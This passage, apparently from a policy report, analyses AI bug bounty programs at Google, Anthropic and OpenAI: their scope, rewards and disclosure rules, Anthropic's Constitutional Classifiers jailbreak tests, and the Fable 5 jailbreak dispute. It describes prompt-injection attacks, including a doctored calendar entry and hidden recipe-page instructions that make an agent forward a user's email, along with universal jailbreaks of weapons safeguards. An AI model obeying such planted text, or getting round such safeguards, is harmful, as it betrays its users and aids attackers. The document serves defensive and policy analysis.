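A common harm doesn't always need a bounty. Users encounter false answers every day and can report them without a reward, so paying for each report would mostly buy evidence the vendor already has. Bounties are more useful for flaws that take skill to find, including the kind of systematic failure that the OLMo judges wanted. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track content problems through dedicated reporting channels and share data with outside researchers, but they do not argue that all of these problems should be in scope.

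Policies have also sometimes lagged behind research. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but the first vendors to explicitly accept reports of such attacks, Google and Microsoft, did so in 2023. The study lists Asana, which makes work management software, as accepting prompt injection reports in 2020. That date may be an error, because the paper gives both March and June, and both are more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

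### The case against paying for jailbreaks

The most common reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws were that they saw no demonstrable impact (eight vendors) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five said the results could not be reproduced reliably, four said the risk was low and two said they could not patch the problem. The strength of the argument from expected behavior depends on how well the vendor describes what it expects. OLMo's developers, for example, dealt with bad legal advice from the model by changing its documentation.

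Google has given the fullest explanation for excluding jailbreaks. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. This is a good reason to ignore someone who tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not someone who gets usable instructions for a weapon, because the likely victim is a stranger outside the session. Brown and Jaycox also acknowledged that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects".

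They also warned that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be impossible. That would weaken the case for paying for each one. Suppose a safeguard has 20 weaknesses that are equally easy to find. Fixing one removes 5% of an attacker's options. If there are 10,000, the same fix removes 0.01%. Ordinary software is never perfectly secure either, but companies still pay for reports of vulnerabilities because each fix usually closes a particular hole.

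But one fix may work against many jailbreaks. If a researcher finds a method that defeats a safeguard on a wide range of requests, the developer can train a filter against the method as well as the individual prompts. Anthropic's safety bounty focused on universal jailbreaks largely for this reason. Even without a fix, a developer can learn from a report that a safeguard is too weak for a planned release.

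Reproducibility is a more practical obstacle. Google's staff sometimes could not tell whether a report was wrong, whether they had tested it incorrectly or whether the behavior appeared only once in a hundred attempts. In that last case, someone who tries the prompt 20 times has an 82% chance of not seeing the behavior. It takes about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer can usually run that many, but they could still be useless if the model has changed or the settings are different. Brown and Jaycox said Google would look for ways to collect the necessary technical details without harming users' privacy. *FLARE-AI* later found that most reporting systems asked only for the model's name or left further details to open-ended fields.

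Ten policies accept reports of prompt injection and four exclude them, while three accept reports of jailbreaks and eight exclude them. Unreliable results and the lack of a complete fix cannot explain the whole difference, because prompt injection also may work only some of the time, and a patch for one attack may not stop the next. A more likely explanation is that a prompt injection usually harms the vendor's own customer, while the worst jailbreaks harm outsiders, so the vendor has less commercial reason to pay for jailbreak reports.

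The number of reports is probably the best argument for keeping ordinary jailbreaks out of a bounty program, as OLMo's judges learned. Google also found it hard to decide whether two jailbreaks were duplicates, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. One solution is to treat two prompts as duplicates if the same fix blocks both. But usually only the developer can test this, so the researcher would have to trust the company on another decision.

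### Google's self-run program

Google runs its AI bounty itself. It started the program in October 2023 by extending its bounty for product abuse, and it excluded jailbreaks from the start (Google, 2023). In its first year or so, the program received more than 140 AI reports and paid over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate in Google's other programs. At the end of 2024, Brown and Jaycox said Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other excluded flaws.

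In October 2025, Google moved AI flaws into a separate program with clearer rules, but still excluded jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google did not consider a reward program "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asked users to report such issues through its products. The attacks covered by the new rules include those that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, steal model parameters or persistently manipulate another person's AI environment.

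Google excludes prompt injections only when they do no more than produce bad content, though SecurityWeek also listed prompt injection in general as out of scope. heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* gives the example of a doctored calendar entry that makes Google's assistant open someone's smart shutters, which qualifies because the attack acts on a victim's property without permission. *FLARE-AI* reports that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends the fourth, content violations, elsewhere.

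Google's highest basic reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search, Gmail or the Gemini app. The same attack on a less central product, such as the coding agent Jules, earns up to $15,000. Bonuses for a particularly good or novel report can raise the maximum to $30,000. A Google panel decides the rewards.

Much of the early money came from an invitation-only AI hacking event that Google held in Tokyo in April 2025. It produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The rewards averaged about $5,700 per report and totaled eight times what the public program had paid for AI flaws in its first year. Because Google chose the participants, the event is better evidence of what experts can find when a company invites them to concentrate on its products than of what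 an ordinary researcher can expect. heise's *Google*, an article on the year's payouts, puts the 2025 total for AI flaws at $890,000, about 5% of the $17 million that Google paid across all its programs.

Google's arrangement has no middleman, but the company still makes the important decisions, as companies do on HackerOne. Researchers mainly lose the platform's mediation.

Google's stated policy gives researchers more freedom to publish than HackerOne's usual setting, which lets a company refuse publication. Google does not try to control what researchers publish ("We buy bugs, not silence," Brown and Jaycox wrote), but it asks them for reasonable notice and pays only if they give it time to fix the bug.

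Google can also change its rules at any time. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its separate bounty for open-source software, after receiving many invalid automated submissions. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. A HackerOne customer could also change its rules, but the platform's change log can leave a public record of the old ones. For companies that run their own programs, Piao and colleagues often had to rely on whatever copies the Internet Archive had saved.

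### What the public commitments ask for

Google presented its 2023 AI bounty as a way to carry out a promise to the White House. Three of the vendors that actively encouraged AI reports also cited government-backed commitments in their policies. Outsiders could judge a company's scope against these commitments, but the commitments leave companies a lot of discretion.

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The fourth calls on them to encourage people to disclose weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", through bounties, contests or prizes, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". An unpaid VDP would not satisfy this wording, but a company can satisfy it by adding its chatbot to an ordinary security bounty, even one that excludes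 jailbreaks. Google's program met the commitment this way, although it did little about unsafe behaviors, the only example the text gives.

The July version of the commitment also covered only models more powerful than any then released. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's best existing model. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

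No one had the job of checking whether the companies did what they had promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using information the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score across all eight commitments was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The paper used two yes-or-no indicators for outside reporting: whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes, and whether it had included AI systems in an existing bounty. Neither indicator, as worded, requires the program to accept reports of unsafe behavior. Scoring the two separately may also be too strict, since the original commitment lets a company choose either option.

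The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is weaker on bounties. It encourages organizations to "consider" making it easier for outsiders and users to report problems after release, and gives bounties, contests and prizes only as examples, so a company can follow it without running a bounty. It also encourages companies to document reported incidents and reduce the risks they reveal, so running a bounty without acting on the reports would not be enough. Reporting channels should, where appropriate, be open to "a diverse set of stakeholders". A simple public form might meet this provision, but an invitation-only program for security experts would not meet it by itself.

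The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has more legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and calls for developers to keep monitoring them after release. The chapter lists bug bounties as a possible method, along with user feedback and anonymous reporting channels. Developers must take the list into account but need not use every method on it.

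A bounty cannot replace everything else in that chapter. Signatories also agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, which a public bounty on a finished product does not provide. The risks classed as most serious in the chapter include help with chemical and biological weapons, and a developer would learn very little about those from a bounty that pays for reports of data theft but rejects all jailbreaks.

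## Anthropic's programs on HackerOne

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has separate bounty programs on HackerOne for security vulnerabilities, including those that allow data theft, and for universal jailbreaks. Anyone can report a security vulnerability and publish the details once Anthropic agrees. The jailbreak program is open only to researchers Anthropic has accepted, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. HackerOne also hosted an unpaid disclosure program, which Anthropic closed to new reports in May 2026.

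| | Unpaid disclosure program | Public security bounty | Model safety bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Closed to new reports on May 7, 2026 | Opened on May 7, 2026 | Focused on universal jailbreaks since August 2024 |
| Scope | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's websites, apps and other online systems | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's infrastructure and code | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats |
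| Reward | None | Paid, but the policy text names only two discretionary awards of $100 | Up to $35,000 |
| Access | Open | Open | By application and invitation |
| Judge | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Publication | After written notice from Anthropic | After written confirmation from Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |

### Reporting a security vulnerability

When Anthropic (2026) closed the unpaid program, it told researchers to send new reports to the bounty program and promised to keep triaging existing ones. The main change is that valid reports can now earn money. One of the $100 awards is for a report that leads Anthropic to describe a security risk in its documentation. Researchers can therefore earn at least something when the company responds to a report by changing its description of the product, as OLMo's developers did.

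Anthropic's bounty policy on HackerOne excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks researchers to email it about these problems, and the policy does not mention a reward for doing so. It also does not mention prompt injection, so researchers have to work out for themselves which attacks count as vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's plans for fixing bugs also affect who gets paid. Claude Code, its coding agent, normally asks for the user's permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic is working on a general fix for ways around this check. It still welcomes reports of such bypasses but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates. It also treats products in preview or beta as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably means smaller rewards when those products have had the least testing.

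Researchers may not reveal even that a vulnerability exists until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can, and the policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. Yet Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. HackerOne's rules sometimes let a researcher publish after a long silence, unless the program's policy forbids it, and Anthropic could argue that its policy does.

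Anthropic is stricter with other companies than with itself. When it finds a serious flaw in someone else's software, it follows a publication deadline. That deadline will fall to 30 days in 2027, according to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). A similar deadline for Anthropic's own replies would make its support for publication much more credible.

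In July 2026, Anthropic's website still had the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from its old, unpaid program. Anthropic's security.txt file sends reports to the HackerOne form but links to the old policy for the rules. This should rarely cause harm, because the two policies are similar. Both include a safe harbor for researchers whom Anthropic judges to have acted in good faith, for example. But a researcher who follows the link won't learn that there is a bounty.

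### How the model safety bounty grew

Anthropic already had a private HackerOne program for safety problems in its released models when it announced the new bounty in August 2024. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot output, although Anthropic's earlier program came close.

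In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. The program covered cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic linked the program to its White House and G7 commitments. It fits the White House's example of "unsafe behaviors" far better than Google's bounty did. HackerOne then reprinted the announcement on its own site as *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which also gave its customer publicity.

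In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for a short round on another unreleased version of the safeguards. When the round ended, it moved the participants to a continuing program on Claude Opus 4, which it released that month. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a slightly different reward range, from $1,500 to $26,000. The maximum has since risen to $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

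The rewards more than doubled while the scope shrank to biological threats. Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to open the bounty more broadly. It now takes applications continuously but still chooses who may take part. Accepted researchers get free access to a copy of the latest model with its safeguards, and a set of harmful questions that they try to make it answer. Anthropic scores the answers for detail and accuracy with an internal rubric and decides at its sole discretion whether to pay.

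Anthropic also uses the program to test whether its monitoring software detects participants' jailbreak attempts. It wants the bounty to be the central place for reporting jailbreaks that people have already posted publicly. Anthropic may use, share and publish everything participants submit, indefinitely.

### The tests of the Constitutional Classifiers

This program tests safeguards called Constitutional Classifiers. These AI models check users' requests and Claude's answers, and stop the conversation if it looks dangerous. To train them, Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, called the "constitution", and has a language model generate examples of both.

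*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first large test. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An AI grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and, for most of the test, let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

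The participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

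Anthropic paid out $95,000, including nearly $3,000 for completing surveys about working hours. The rest, paid as bounties, comes to about $20 per estimated hour of work. Anthropic's safeguards report gives a figure of $520 an hour, but that is for a skilled researcher who earns the full $26,000 after 50 hours, and it excludes everyone who tries and fails.

This was a strong result for the classifiers, but they were too strict for ordinary use because they would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues also built a more practical version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but they tested it with automated attacks instead of the bounty participants. The grading was also easier to beat than the safeguards. Many high-scoring answers were long and full of technical detail but probably not very useful to someone building a weapon.

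The method in one report at first seemed to get answers to every question, but Anthropic had connected the classifiers incorrectly, so the system kept sending a little text after they flagged an answer. The OLMo judges had found a similar mistake in how the organizers had connected their filter. A bounty on the complete system can reveal such errors, which a test of the classifier alone would miss.

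Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to explain why partial success may not help an attacker much. Suppose that making a weapon takes ten steps and that, like the best participant, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. The chance of getting all ten is

0.6¹⁰ = 0.6%

In the model, the steps are independent and equally hard. A real attacker might look up some missing steps elsewhere or switch between jailbreaks, so the true protection could be much weaker.

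### The public challenge and later rounds

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a different version of the classifiers, this time with eight questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages, and four teams shared $55,000. One team got answers to all eight questions with a universal jailbreak, another with a nearly universal one, and two with several separate jailbreaks.

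Anthropic describes the 339 as the people who got past the first question, so the number who tried was probably higher. Each winner needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. In its report, Anthropic also concludes that the jailbreaks made Claude's answers less detailed. The average scores support this for seven of the eight questions, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's. Participants also had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed.

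Thousands of hours of invited work in the first test found no universal jailbreak, but a week of public attacks in the later challenge found one in a related system. That is a good reason not to treat the first test as proof that universal jailbreaks were infeasible. The two tests used different classifiers and questions, so comparing them can't show whether the larger number of participants explains the different results.

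*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported results for four further systems, again with HackerOne's support. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail, and as universal if it answered all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
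| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Newest version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers found no universal jailbreak in the newest version in about 1,736 hours of work, and it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which removes the main weakness of the 2024 test. But it also received the fewest attempts, at 198,000. If it were no better than the previous generation, that many attempts would be expected to produce 198 ÷ 695 × 4 = 1.14 universal jailbreaks. Assuming that discoveries are independent, the chance of finding none would be about 32%. This result is encouraging, but by itself is weak evidence of an improvement.

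Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version, but experts working outside the program did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty can prove that a weakness exists and give a rough idea of how much work it takes to find. If participants find nothing, outsiders mostly learn that those particular people did not succeed with the questions, tools and rewards they had.

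The size of the reward affects who takes part. For someone whose time is worth $50 an hour, 50 hours of work costs $2,500, so even a $35,000 prize is worth pursuing only if their chance of winning is above 7%. In the public challenge, only 4 of the 339 people who passed the first question (1.2%) answered all eight. Many of the others surely worked less than 50 hours, but the bounty still makes financial sense mainly for people who are confident they are much better than average.

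Anthropic relies on bug bounty results for important decisions. Its AI Safety Level 3 rules apply to models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education make weapons of mass destruction. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic uses bounty results to argue that its protections meet those rules. It predicts that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak will be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days.

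That would still mean about 36 to 73 days a year. The figure was judged rather than measured, and it depends partly on bounty researchers finding jailbreaks before attackers do and reporting them to Anthropic. According to the report, this could fail if jailbreaks were worth more than the bounty pays, and Anthropic says it will watch black markets for signs of this.

HackerOne helped recruit participants and run the tests, but Anthropic wrote the questions, chose the participants, graded the answers and published the results. HackerOne's involvement therefore does not make the tests an independent audit. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, also attacked versions of the system. Their attacks are better evidence of outside scrutiny, although Cunningham and colleagues mention them only in their acknowledgments.

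### The argument over secrecy

Participants in the model safety bounty may say that the program exists and that they take part in it. Without Anthropic's permission, they may not disclose jailbreaks ("even resolved ones"), the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models or the names of other participants. Researchers in the public security bounty must also wait for Anthropic's agreement before publishing, but that program's rules are based on the premise that they have a right to publish.

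The case for keeping biological jailbreaks secret is strong. Anthropic considers a publicly known universal jailbreak the most likely way for someone to get sustained help with a weapon from its models. The winners of the public challenge needed 33 hours or more to find their methods, and a published method would save an attacker most of that work. Publishing the test questions could also be dangerous, since they point to the information that Anthropic thinks a weapon maker would need.

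Even after a jailbreak is fixed, publishing it is not completely safe. Anthropic tested a rapid repair by training a classifier on variations of earlier attacks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Minor adjustments can often take 1 to 10 days, while fixing a more basic weakness can take weeks or months. Publishing the exact method also does much less to help the public protect itself than publishing a software vulnerability does, because users can patch software or switch it off, but only Anthropic can repair Claude's safeguards.

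The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether a fix works. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a complaint from a researcher who, with colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University, had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher says that Anthropic called the problems resolved, but that one of the jailbreaks still worked months later with exactly the same prompts, and that the company did not answer further reports.

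This is one person's account, and some of the answers were about ordinary crimes, such as making illegal drugs, which the model safety bounty does not cover. But it shows why the words "even resolved ones" matter, because a participant in the private program who found that a supposedly resolved jailbreak still worked could tell Anthropic but would need its permission to tell anyone else.

Other developers may also miss useful warnings. In its public bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organizations. The private program's published rules contain no such exception, so a participant whose method also worked on a competitor's model could break the agreement by warning the competitor.

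Secrecy also stops helping once someone else finds the same method. Zorz explains that Anthropic is shortening its deadline for flaws in other companies' software because AI makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. This is probably true of jailbreaks too, although publishing one before it is fixed would still make the problem worse.

Anthropic treats some information about jailbreaks as safe enough to publish. Its papers describe general types of attack, and HackerOne listed several that had succeeded the month after the public challenge. The company can therefore choose which findings to publish, while participants can't publicly correct a description they think is misleading.

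On balance, Anthropic has good reasons to keep working prompts and test questions secret, possibly for years, but much weaker reasons to stop researchers from saying that a serious jailbreak existed, when they reported it and how long the fix took. It could publish those facts itself and let a government testing institute confirm the fix. Researchers could then hold the company to account without giving attackers a method.

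### Who reported the Fable 5 jailbreak

The jailbreak with the greatest political consequences so far came from outside both bounty programs. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos 5 model with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Within days, Amazon researchers found a way around some of those safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company.

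*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the report reached the government. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had been leading the government's response to Mythos, and he did so the same day.

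On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get government approval before giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the company had a fair chance to respond. An official said the government had spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Tom's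 Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*.

They also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had also asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. According to Fortune (2026), she described the technique as very simple.

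If Anthropic's tests are right, this finding gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But officials had reason to worry about what else the method might get the model to do, especially since Anthropic had warned that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

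Neither Anthropic's account nor Herrera and Nolan's mentions a bounty report filed before the controls began. The public bounty excluded jailbreaks, and the model safety bounty had moved away from the cybersecurity jailbreaks it covered in 2024. Anthropic did not announce a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 until June 30, the day the controls ended.

An earlier program of this kind might have found the jailbreak sooner, but it probably would not have prevented the dispute. Amazon had no trouble reaching Anthropic, but there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was or when the government should intervene. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

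Anthropic's published draft rates a cyber jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain the method. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do rates 0 regardless of the other factors. For example, a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it.

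Anthropic's findings about the weaker models would put the Amazon jailbreak at or near the bottom of this scale. The comparison with existing tools is sensible, but the company whose model the government had just restricted led the drafting, so officials would have good reason to want someone else to do the scoring. The draft also gives a jailbreak no points for availability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but a non-disclosure agreement can then lower a jailbreak's rating without making the model safer.

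Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. A researcher in the private biology program is not free, as Jassy was, to report one directly to officials, because the published rules make no exception for telling a government. Officials would depend mainly on Anthropic to decide which jailbreaks found in that program were significant.

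## OpenAI's programs on and off Bugcrowd

OpenAI runs three bounty programs. Two are public and hosted on Bugcrowd. The security bounty opened in April 2023, and the Safety Bug Bounty, which covers other flaws that could cause material harm, opened in March 2026. The third program is private, and researchers apply through OpenAI's own website. Like Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, it pays for universal jailbreaks of the models' biology safeguards.

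### Rising rewards for security flaws

When OpenAI launched its security bounty, it offered $200 to $20,000 per report and had Bugcrowd manage submissions and rewards (OpenAI, 2023). *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reports that researchers found 14 flaws within 24 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, which is about 12 a month. The first day brought more than an average month, much like the early rush that Walshe measured on HackerOne.

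Few researchers could expect a payment close to $20,000. In July 2024, OpenAI's Bugcrowd page listed the usual range as $200 to $6,500. OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025, but only for exceptional critical findings (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). A year later, the average payment over three months was $590.95, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. That is less than the $786 Walshe found for medium-severity vulnerabilities on HackerOne several years earlier, and it covers about 12 hours of work at $50 an hour.

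The increase in November 2026 should matter to more people. In *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than fourfold on average. A critical vulnerability in a core product, such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, can now earn up to $30,000. The base maximum for exceptional findings is still $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

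The bonuses reward high-quality reports and repeat participation. OpenAI has a five-tier loyalty program, so a regular participant can earn more than a newcomer for the same finding. It also plans short campaigns that pay extra for testing newly launched features, whereas Anthropic initially classes preview products as "non-core". OpenAI applied the new bounty ranges to reports it had not yet paid for and topped up bounties from the previous 30 days.

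OpenAI also tests its security outside Bugcrowd. In 2025, it hired the security company SpecterOps to simulate attacks on its infrastructure. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced plans for another internal "security sprint", in which its staff and researchers from the company Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to attack its systems. Pogorelec adds that OpenAI's engineers already use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes, in an effort called Defense Factory.

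Paying outsiders more can make sense even as AI improves the company's own search for vulnerabilities. A higher reward can win over would-be attackers, as *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* describes, and can compensate researchers for the longer search needed once AI tools have removed the easy ones.

### What the Safety Bug Bounty accepts

In 2024, OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its bounty because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked researchers to report them through a separate form and said it might reward academic research on them, but only in very limited cases.

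The Safety Bug Bounty pays for some flaws that are not security vulnerabilities, but OpenAI still requires a specific problem that it can fix. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*, a flaw must lie in the design or implementation of an active product, let an attacker cause material harm, and have a clear remedy. OpenAI says it cannot reward requests for "general product improvements".

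Many of the rules concern agents, which are AI products that carry out tasks for a user, such as browsing websites or handling email. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of three kinds of agent flaw:

- An attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. This must work at least 50% of the time.
- An agent does something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale.
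- An agent does something else that could be harmful. The report must show that the harm is plausible and material.

The last category is broad, but its limits are unclear. It seems to include cases where an agent mistakenly deletes a user's files with no attacker involved, whereas the general rule reported by ITPro requires that an attacker be able to abuse the flaw. A researcher would do well to ask OpenAI before spending much time on such a case.

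The program also pays for reports of flaws that leak OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about its models' reasoning, or that let users evade account restrictions and bans. These flaws mainly threaten the company. Piao and colleagues found a similar pattern among other vendors. Nearly all of those that mentioned model extraction accepted reports of it.

This program excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are minor, such as making a model use rude language or give information that anyone could find with a search engine. The exclusion also covers much more serious jailbreaks, such as one that gets detailed help with a cyberattack. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that offer "direct paths to user harm" and have a discrete fix. A jailbreak that helps with a cyberattack doesn't fit that wording well, because the victim would probably be someone other than the user.

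The maximum reward was $7,500 at launch, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. It is for severe, consistently reproducible flaws for which researchers recommend clear fixes. OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much.

### The 50% rule

OpenAI's announcement applies the 50% reproduction threshold to text that hijacks an agent. For other flaws, OpenAI asks for consistent reproduction but gives no figure.

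The rule makes reports much easier to check. If an attack works half the time, someone who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. With a clear threshold, researchers also know when their work is good enough to submit, a standard the OLMo judges had to work out during the event.

OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many attempts a researcher must make, and small samples are unreliable near the 50% threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of working at least five times in ten, and one with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of working fewer than five times. With 100 attempts, the chances of these errors drop to about 3% and 2%. Researchers whose attacks work only slightly more than half the time should run many more than ten trials, or OpenAI may get a different result when it repeats the test.

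The larger problem is that the risk also depends on how many agents read the attacker's text, and an attacker can put the same text where many will read it. An attack that works 20% of the time fails the 50% rule, but it hijacks about 2,000 agents if 10,000 read the page. An attack that works 60% of the time passes the rule, but it hijacks only about 60 agents if 100 read the page.

The 50% threshold can also exclude an attack that OpenAI has only partly fixed. If a new safeguard reduces an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, the attack no longer qualifies. OpenAI could keep the threshold for ordinary reports and accept a lower rate when the harm is severe or the attack is easy to spread.

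### A borderline report

In a hypothetical example, a researcher hides instructions on a recipe website for ChatGPT's agent to open the user's email and forward the latest message to a stranger. The agent encounters them when it visits the page to make a shopping list. The researcher tests the attack on their own accounts, as the rules require, and it works in 13 of 20 attempts. In the report, the researcher recommends that the agent ask the user before sending mail to a new address.

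This report belongs in the Safety Bug Bounty because a third party's text hijacked the agent, the agent leaked private information, and the attack succeeded in 65% of trials. The report also proposes a specific fix. Its main weakness is the small sample, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 41% to 85% for the true success rate. Another 80 trials would make the case much stronger.

The report is borderline because the attacker has read someone else's mail, which sounds like an ordinary security vulnerability, but the user had given the agent permission to read and send mail, and the agent misused it. OpenAI's rules list this kind of attack under safety.

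If the user had allowed the agent only to read mail and it sent the message anyway, the software would have failed to enforce a permission. OpenAI sends flaws that give access to data or functions "beyond authorized permissions" to the security program, so the report would probably belong there. Quinn's article lists such access among the flaws that the safety program rewards, which contradicts OpenAI's announcement.

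A researcher who chooses the wrong form should not lose the bounty for that reason alone, because OpenAI's teams can move reports between the two programs. But the choice can affect the payment. Although the same stranger receives the user's mail in both versions, the security version could earn up to $30,000 under the November 2026 rates if OpenAI rated it critical, compared with the $7,500 maximum announced for the safety program.

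### What Bugcrowd decides

Bugcrowd hosts the two public programs but has limited influence on individual decisions. Under the security program's 2024 rules, most reports get their initial priority from Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, a standard ranking of common kinds of flaw. OpenAI may then change the priority and the reward at its "sole discretion", but it promises the researcher a detailed explanation if it lowers a rating. HackerOne's customers have similar power over severity ratings.

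OpenAI's own safety and security teams triage reports to the Safety Bug Bounty and decide which program should handle them. The Safety Bug Bounty otherwise follows the security program's rules, with several additions, according to SecurityWeek.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What is in scope | OpenAI |
| Initial priority of most security reports | Bugcrowd's standard list |
| Final priority and reward | OpenAI |
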